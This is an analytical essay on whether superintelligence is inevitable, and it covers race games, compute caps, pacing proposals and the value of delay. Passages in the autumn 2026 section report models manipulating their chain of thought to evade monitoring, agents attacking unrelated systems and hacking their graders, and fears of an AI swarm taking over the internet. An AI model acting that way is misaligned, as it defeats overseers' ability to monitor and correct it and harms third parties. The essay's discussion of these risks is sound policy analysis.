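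These cases show that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but not that telephones were unavoidable, because nobody was trying to avoid them. The sample also leaves out the years in which an invention was possible but nobody pursued it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives penicillin as an example in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

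The Mechanize founders also compare civilisations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around plazas, used money and kept professional armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw the same conclusion from evolution, where vertebrates and octopuses developed camera-like eyes independently.

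Societies that developed separately do resemble each other, but only broadly. The Aztecs had no iron tools and no carts, although craftsmen in the region put wheels on small clay figures. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people with knotted cords instead of writing. Complex eyes evolved many times, but only one kind of animal has built telescopes. The similarities are decent evidence that large societies tend to develop irrigation and taxes, but much weaker evidence that they must build one particular machine, or that they will develop technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", as the founders put it.

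Barnett and colleagues' most direct argument about AI is that replacing workers is more productive than assisting them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, so the cleaner's time limits how much work gets done, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI that assists people is only a stage, because companies that replace workers will outcompete companies that help them, and countries that refuse AI will fall behind.

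This argument is convincing wherever buyers care only about the result and the price. It is less convincing where people want a human in the role, as with a priest or a footballer, or where the law requires one, as on a jury. Keeping human juries would hardly affect a country's ability to compete in trade. Even with such exceptions, though, machines could still do most work.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

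When someone calls full automation inevitable, they may mean only that it is possible, because no law of nature prevents it. Or they may mean that it is certain to happen eventually, soon, or in one particular form. Barnett and colleagues begin with possibility, saying that a machine could in principle perform any task, and end with the "inexorable march" of one fairly specific future.

A person can be sure that automation will come eventually without thinking it is close, as Erdil's own forecast shows. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks there is about an even chance that it will not have arrived by then. He put the chance of a self-reinforcing explosion in AI research over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent.

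Erdil and Barnett have also disagreed with each other about how soon AI will drive substantial economic growth. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a discussion they recorded when both worked at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil thought it would take 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15. They later signed an essay that treats the outcome as fixed, a view they could share without agreeing on the timing.

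Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil on the podcast, has nearly the opposite combination of views. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that people will probably lose control of AI soon afterwards unless they substantially slow the AI companies down.

Even if full automation is almost certain to arrive eventually, restraint could delay it by decades. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any given year. It will then almost certainly arrive within a few centuries, and the chance that it has arrived reaches one half after about 34 years. If some form of restraint cuts the yearly chance to 1 percent, full automation is still practically certain in the long run, but the chance takes about 69 years to reach one half. Most of the adults alive at the start would then probably die before full automation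 arrived.

The founders' remark that barriers "only delay the inevitable" therefore doesn't show that barriers are pointless. Medicine only delays death, and few people think it pointless. Grace describes the same mistake as a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, so that if people can't delay AI forever, any shorter delay counts as none.

The founders have a serious argument against delay. They expect full automation to bring great abundance and cures that would extend billions of lives. If they are right, many people would die during a long delay who might otherwise have lived. But they do not weigh this against the chance that people lose control of the machines. If extra years of preparation would lower that chance, people can influence the outcome by choosing the timing.

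The form of automation is also less settled than its date. Even if machines could do every job, it would still be undecided who owns them, whether people can overrule them and which abilities come first. Early choices like these can last a long time. Most nuclear power stations, for example, cool their reactors with ordinary water, partly because the US Navy chose that design for its submarines in the 1950s. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

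The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automation will fully replace human workers. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects radically different jobs and a partnership of humans and AI that he calls "co-superintelligence". Barnett and colleagues would answer that the human partner will eventually slow the machine down. They are probably right wherever speed decides who wins, but their argument is weaker where people want a human partner for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for the result.

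### Technologies that people held back

If people cannot refuse useful technologies, history should contain few cases where they have. The founders discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams did the same job at a similar cost. They argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. In their view, restraint fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military gains. In the 1990s, for instance, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

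Nuclear weapons are their main example, and it supports their argument only in part. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Dozens of other countries could probably have built them but haven't, many of them because an ally protects them. But nobody prevented the first bomb from being built, and nobody has managed to eliminate nuclear weapons since. Governments have been better at stopping a technology from spreading than at stopping it from appearing, and limiting the spread would help little if the first fully automated economy is the one that matters.

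Human cloning is a better example of restraint. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly cloned a person. Grace adds human genetic modification, which countries barely pursue despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it. China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies. The founders' explanation, that the payoff is too slow to tempt anyone, is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test because they can describe any technology that people have refused as only delayed.

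The history of biological weapons helps explain why restraint lasts. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous programme. But the United States does not seem to have lost much by keeping its promise, since it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and diseases act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own population. Anyone who ignored the American encryption rules, by contrast, got the full benefit at once and could copy the program for free.

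A case from medicine suggests that restraint can last even when the benefits would be quick. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A working vaccine would have been valuable immediately, but no foreign power could have used it to overtake the United States, and few companies want to develop a vaccine they can't test or sell there. The founders' rule therefore needs the qualification that a quick gain defeats restraint when someone beyond the reach of the restrictions can take it.

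AI has some features of each case. A trained model is software, so people can copy it as easily as an encryption program. But training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, which makes a big project harder to hide than a biological laboratory. How soon AI brings its benefits is less clear. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have broad but delayed effects on military strength, because much of the benefit comes indirectly through higher productivity. If AI follows that pattern, the first country to develop it will get a smaller head start than Barnett and colleagues assume. AI that speeds up its own development might greatly shorten the delay, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether it will.

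### Competition and choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe had already developed a more careful form of determinism. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he complained that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike. MacIntyre (2015) also took the idea seriously. In *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, he defended as plausible the two theses he considered its basic components, which he called the inexorability thesis and the autonomy thesis.

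Dafoe argued, in a theory called military-economic adaptationism, that people who emphasise choice and people who emphasise constraint can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look. Over a single decade, engineers, customers and officials choose between designs, but over centuries and across the whole world, competition filters those choices. States that adopt effective weapons and productive industries tend to conquer their rivals, outgrow them or inspire them to do the same, while states that refuse lose influence. The arrangements that survive therefore look as if technology had dictated them, even though nobody forced any particular decision.

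Japan illustrates this. Its armies used firearms widely in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. After the wars ended, the shoguns controlled gun-making and limited contact with Europe, and Japanese guns hardly improved for about two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. A determinist can cite that outcome, but some eight generations had lived under a different choice before it. Japan could maintain that choice as long as military competition was weak.

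On this account, competition decides only what affects wars and markets. A country can keep juries, religious services, and anything else that doesn't make it fall behind. The comparison with a stream also fails because people, unlike water, can change how fiercely they compete, for example by negotiating treaties. The policy writer Dean Ball has said that no single "we" decides where technology goes, but according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, he concludes from this that individuals can change its direction.

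### A race between two countries

A simple game shows when competition leaves no good alternative to racing. Two countries each decide whether to race towards full automation or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

| One country's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
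| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning alone is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning alone risks loss of control | 2 | 1 |

When winning alone is safe, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best version of the founders' argument. Goodwill won't solve it, because even a country that trusts its rival does better by racing. The countries would need something that changes the scores, such as penalties for cheating.

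Now suppose a country racing alone might lose control of its AI, so that racing alone is worth only 2. If the rival holds back, holding back is now the best response, because it is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is still the best response. Both countries holding back and both countries racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half.

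Grace used games like these to argue that AI may not be an arms race. In one of them, a player who builds AI loses 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 10. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, while each player gets 0 if neither builds. But if one player builds, the other can expect −10 from holding back and −6 from building too, so each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

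The best choice in Grace's game changes with the chance of disaster. Below 45 percent, a player always does better by building. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player does best to copy the other, and above 90 percent neither should build, even if the other does. Grace made up the numbers, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the lower threshold depends heavily on her assumption that a disaster that destroys everything is no worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, that threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than coming second should therefore want to hold back even at a fairly modest risk, provided the rival will too.

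Some experts put the risk well above that. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible carries a 50 percent chance of disaster, and he wants developers to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). People who think the risk is tiny will see the ordinary arms race instead. Grace (2023) adds in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

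Even when a rival refuses to slow down, joining the race may be a mistake. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one case, the rival puts all its effort into speed, the chance that unaligned AI causes a catastrophe is only 7 percent, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. With those settings and a few others, the best choice is to put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of beating it. Grace says her models are flawed and that the answer changes with the settings. Her first guess is that people should "probably" slow AI down, and her main complaint is that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea without much thought.

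She also points out that no treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because everyone can see that it's a bad idea. If building superintelligence were as plainly bad for whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough. The hard cases are those where racing alone is dangerous but still tempting, and where each side has to guess what the other believes.

### Who benefits from the claim

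James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks that people who call superintelligence inevitable benefit from saying so. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he calls forecasts by Sam Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that when the people building AI warn that a godlike machine is coming, they present themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone else safe from it. In his view, this brings them money and authority and draws attention away from present harms, such as the algorithms that watch and direct warehouse workers.

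Mechanize's interest is easier to trace. The company sells training environments that give AI agents programming tasks and grade the results. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million from investors including Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Erdil's debate. By August 2026 Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the technology. In September Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu had worked at Google's AI company, DeepMind, since August. Erdil also works there. Their essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

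A self-serving claim can still be true, and Barnett and colleagues gave their evidence in public, so readers can judge it without trusting them. They may also have founded the company because they already believed the argument. Their interest is still a good reason to check what they left out, above all the risk of losing control of AI. The same caution applies to their critics, since Drago also co-founded a company, Workshop Labs.

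O'Sullivan's account of who benefits also fits poorly with one of his own examples. He says that the role of guardian calls for minimal regulation, but he cites an American executive order that placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest and most capable models, including a duty to share technical information with the government. Companies that wanted to avoid rules would not have chosen that result, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. O'Sullivan also says that the superintelligence story has very little to do with scientific consensus. Experts disagree about dates, but the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought artificial general intelligence likely this century.

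His criticism is stronger as a warning about the effects of believing the claim. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to think a technology is unavoidable, and noted that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism. Citizens who think there is nothing to decide are unlikely to demand a vote. In the race between two countries, a government that believes full automation is inevitable will also expect its rival to race. Once it puts the chance of its rival holding back below one half, racing becomes its best choice, and the prediction comes true partly because people believed it. Wrongly trusting a rival to hold back is also dangerous, since the country that does so scores 0.

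Erdil now seems to leave more room for decisions than the essay did. According to Patel's account of the debate, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs "a plan that actually makes sense" and that antagonising China would be unwise if a global treaty may be necessary. The essay allowed for delay, so a later pause would not contradict it. But a treaty to make superintelligence go well would aim to change the transition's outcome as well as its timing, and negotiating one would have little point if the outcome were already fixed.

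## The proposal to stop short of superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He thinks people can still decide not to build superintelligence, and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he calls its supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants governments to forbid superintelligence until people know how to control it, and to encourage safer kinds of AI in the meantime.

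### What Aguirre would forbid and what he would keep

Aguirre finds the phrase "human-level AI" too vague for a law, since humans differ and AI already beats them at some tasks. He sorts systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, as GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, as AlphaFold does at predicting the shapes of proteins. To count as strongly intelligent, a general system has to match experts across a broad range of tasks.

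Aguirre uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that is strong in all three properties, because that combination would let companies replace people entirely. He thinks such a machine would be a rival to people, and that nobody could control one much more capable than we are. AI that lacks at least one of the properties can remain what he calls Tool AI, and he would keep most of it. His rules get stricter as a system gains properties, and they rely on safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

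| AI system | Rules for training it | Rules for releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| Strong in one | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, plus controls such as a permanent off switch |
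| Above either cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would not ban AGI outright, although he writes in his subtitle of closing the gates to it. A developer could build it with advance approval and release it after guaranteeing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. He hopes that companies, knowing they could not give such a guarantee, would stop trying to build AGI. The absolute ban covers only systems above the caps, which he intends as a barrier to superintelligence.

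When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, no system obviously had all three properties. By late 2026, AI agents could finish tasks that take a person a week, though they still fell short of experts at some work. A regulator who applied Aguirre's definitions strictly might already place some commercial products in the fourth row of the table. His plan would then require withdrawing AI that people use every day or making its developers prove that it is safe. He admits that undoing a release is far harder than preventing one.

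It is also hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. A system that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody writes a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. Aguirre concedes in a note that a very capable general system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests training such systems to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. That might work, but customers pay for AI that gets work done, so companies would always have a reason to undo the training.

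Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of superintelligence. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and that they need better tools. Narrow systems can be powerful without using much computation. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He grants that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost".

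He also rejects the AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. As a comparison, he imagines a fern whose pleasant fronds persuade a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but General Motors will not end up doing what the fern wants. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike ferns, can test each generation and refuse to go further. How much this helps depends on whether the tests keep working.

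### Counting computation

Aguirre would enforce the rules through hardware, because few companies can make advanced chips. ASML makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. He measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which takes about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. The cap on total operations limits how capable a model can become, and the cap on speed limits how fast it can run once trained. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the cap on total operations in about four months.

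The chips could help with enforcement. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, so an inspector would know which chip had replied. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector. A regulator could also license a chip for a small amount of computation at a time and withhold the next licence if something went wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would reserve this power for emergencies.

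In Aguirre's example of how this might happen, the United States first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year it sets up a register of large runs and imposes requirements on chipmakers. It then negotiates an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and together they create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers learned to prove their systems safe.

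Regulation is slow, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Companies that build or run AI strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could show that they had been careless, and victims could pursue every company involved. Executives who were grossly negligent would be personally liable and, in the worst cases, could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was narrow, weak, passive, demonstrably safe, or small, meaning that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

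### How long a fixed cap would last

Aguirre chose 10²⁷ operations because no model at the time had used that many. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

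On those figures, Aguirre's cap would not have stopped any of these models. The limit for his small-system safe harbour could be as high as 10²⁶ operations, so most of them might also have escaped strict liability because Anthropic had trained them efficiently.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a fixed cap allows 36 times as much effective training after two years. Aguirre proposed his cap 21 months ago, so one operation today achieves as much as about 23 did then. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations now is therefore equivalent to one trained with 2.3 × 10²⁷ when he wrote, more than twice his limit. To keep the cap as strict as it was originally, his agency would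 have to lower it to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two years and 4.6 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the level at which companies would have to report a model.

Aguirre anticipated this. He cited a study in which the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and wrote that at such a rate a limit would not stay useful for very long. Even at that slower rate, the same limit would allow about six times as much effective training after two years.

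The largest projects might still exceed the cap. Aguirre counts all the computation that went into a model, including that of any other AI that produced its training data, so his total for a Claude model could be well above Anthropic's. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the disclosure covers most of the models but not all, and that the biggest may have used more. He guesses that a training run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would exceed the cap.

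Aguirre's counting rules also have a gap. When researchers train several models and discard most of them, the discarded models do not count towards the total for the one they keep. A company could therefore run thousands of experiments on more efficient training without getting any closer to the cap, and what it learned would weaken the cap by letting it train more capable models within the same limit.

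### Limiting the research, or the result

One fix is to limit the experiments. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and reduce the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and about half of the total serves customers. They concede that simple reporting would fail if companies were determined to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Someone would still have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable, and a method for making AI more reliable may also do that.

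Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would set a limit on what training achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he recommends measuring this by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its score, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. More efficient training also lowers the score, so a company could not get around the limit by finding a better algorithm for the first stage of training.

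Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models score between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would have to be close together. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 now takes about seven weeks, instead of the roughly eleven months it would have taken at the old rate.

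Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using this one as a limit. The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

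The score is also easy to distort. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's software cuts words into more tokens than OpenAI's does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring the score per letter of a shared text would fix this but wouldn't prevent deliberate cheating. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably make it bad at predicting ordinary text. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other proposals, and would use it as part of a larger scheme.

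These measures seem best used together, because an attempt to avoid one can often be detected by another. A company that switched to reinforcement learning to avoid the limit on perplexity would need a lot of computing power, which auditors could see in its accounts. Aguirre's cap would then be a backstop against the very largest training runs.

### What the laboratories said in autumn 2026

These fixes came out of a debate that the AI companies had started. On September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he asked governments to make international coordination a top priority.

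Pachocki's evidence bears on Aguirre's fern. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. He hoped researchers could repair the method. If they can't, people will lose much of their ability to test each generation of models before it helps to build the next.

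Pachocki thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, such as systems that find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers use them. Companies also face the same pressure to race as the two countries. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right thing to do collectively.

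A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but not a halt. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

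Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to accept them whatever its rivals did. The next steps are limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits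 are great, and Amodei believes developers can build AI safely.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed about the danger but not about who should deal with it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from a slowdown that keeps every competitor where it is. That is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, though it does not make Amodei insincere.

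American antitrust law also favors a legislated limit over a voluntary one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, a limit that a legislature imposes on every company avoids the problem because it requires no agreement among them.

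By then the most capable systems were unreleased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November, and reports that the last is markedly more capable than anything Anthropic has released. On November 24, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their companies could safely release some of their internal models. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

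So far there is more evidence of worry than of slowing down. OpenAI's figures show the fastest progress on record in the year its chief scientist called for restraint. However, promises made in September could hardly have changed much by November.

### Public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This went further than anything a laboratory had offered. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry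 and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 other people later added their names. The range of signatories shows that support for the idea is not confined to one political party. It is weaker evidence that a ban would work, since few of them know much about enforcing one.

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 percent said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation.

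The 64 percent figure combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety with people who would never accept it. The two groups would disagree once someone offered a proof. People also readily agree to wait until something is safe, as most would with a new drug or a bridge. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but only 60 percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. More than a quarter of the public seems to want proof of safety without wanting a ban.

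People give milder answers when asked how they feel about AI in general. Pew Research Center surveys across 25 countries in 2025 found that a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. A worldwide ban would therefore need the consent of countries whose citizens are much less worried than the people who proposed it.

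Americans have firmer views about data centres near their homes. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent opposed a data centre in their own community and only 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby. But 77 percent worried that data centres would raise the price of electricity, so much of this opposition may have nothing to do with superintelligence, and a discount on electricity bills might satisfy some opponents.

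Together, the polls give a government good grounds for stricter rules but weaker grounds for a permanent ban. People answered these questions without being told what they might lose from a long delay.

### The price of waiting

Bostrom, who made the case for posthuman lives, has tried to calculate that loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

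His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, life expectancy with the launch is (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as p is below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

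Hardly anyone would take a 97 percent chance of dying tomorrow for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, which suggests that people do not value extra centuries as much as the years they already expect. Bostrom accounts for this in later versions of the model, where each additional year counts for less. He also models delaying the launch of superintelligence while safety improves, which lowers the risk of disaster but means that some people die before the launch.

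Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year then cuts the risk by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 1,400, or 70 years of life per person. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 700 years on average, a loss of about 17 years, so waiting is better. As the risk falls, each further year of safety work removes less of it, and after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent, waiting is no longer worth it.

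Counting future generations changes the answer, because a delay of a few decades would harm them little, while extinction would mean they never exist. The table uses the same figures and adds a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, ends humanity during the delay.

| Weight given to all future generations together | Best time to wait | Risk accepted at launch |
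|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 19 percent |
| The same as everyone alive today | 16 years | 9 percent |
| Ten times as much | 31 years | 2 percent |
| Overwhelmingly more | 38 years | 1 percent |

The figures are invented, but the direction is reliable as long as the other dangers are small. If the chance of some other catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the longest wait in the table would fall from 38 years to about 17. McAleese (2022) states in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that, in general, delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity when the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and to increase it when the risk from AI is comparatively low. Bostrom left this wider view for later work, though he had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that future generations make even very long delays worthwhile.

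The model probably overstates the urgency even for people alive now. Bostrom gives everyone the same constant risk of death, 1 in 40 each year. The actual rate is roughly 1 in 130, or about 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, because most people are still fairly young. Fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes, so the best wait in the example above would be well over ten years.

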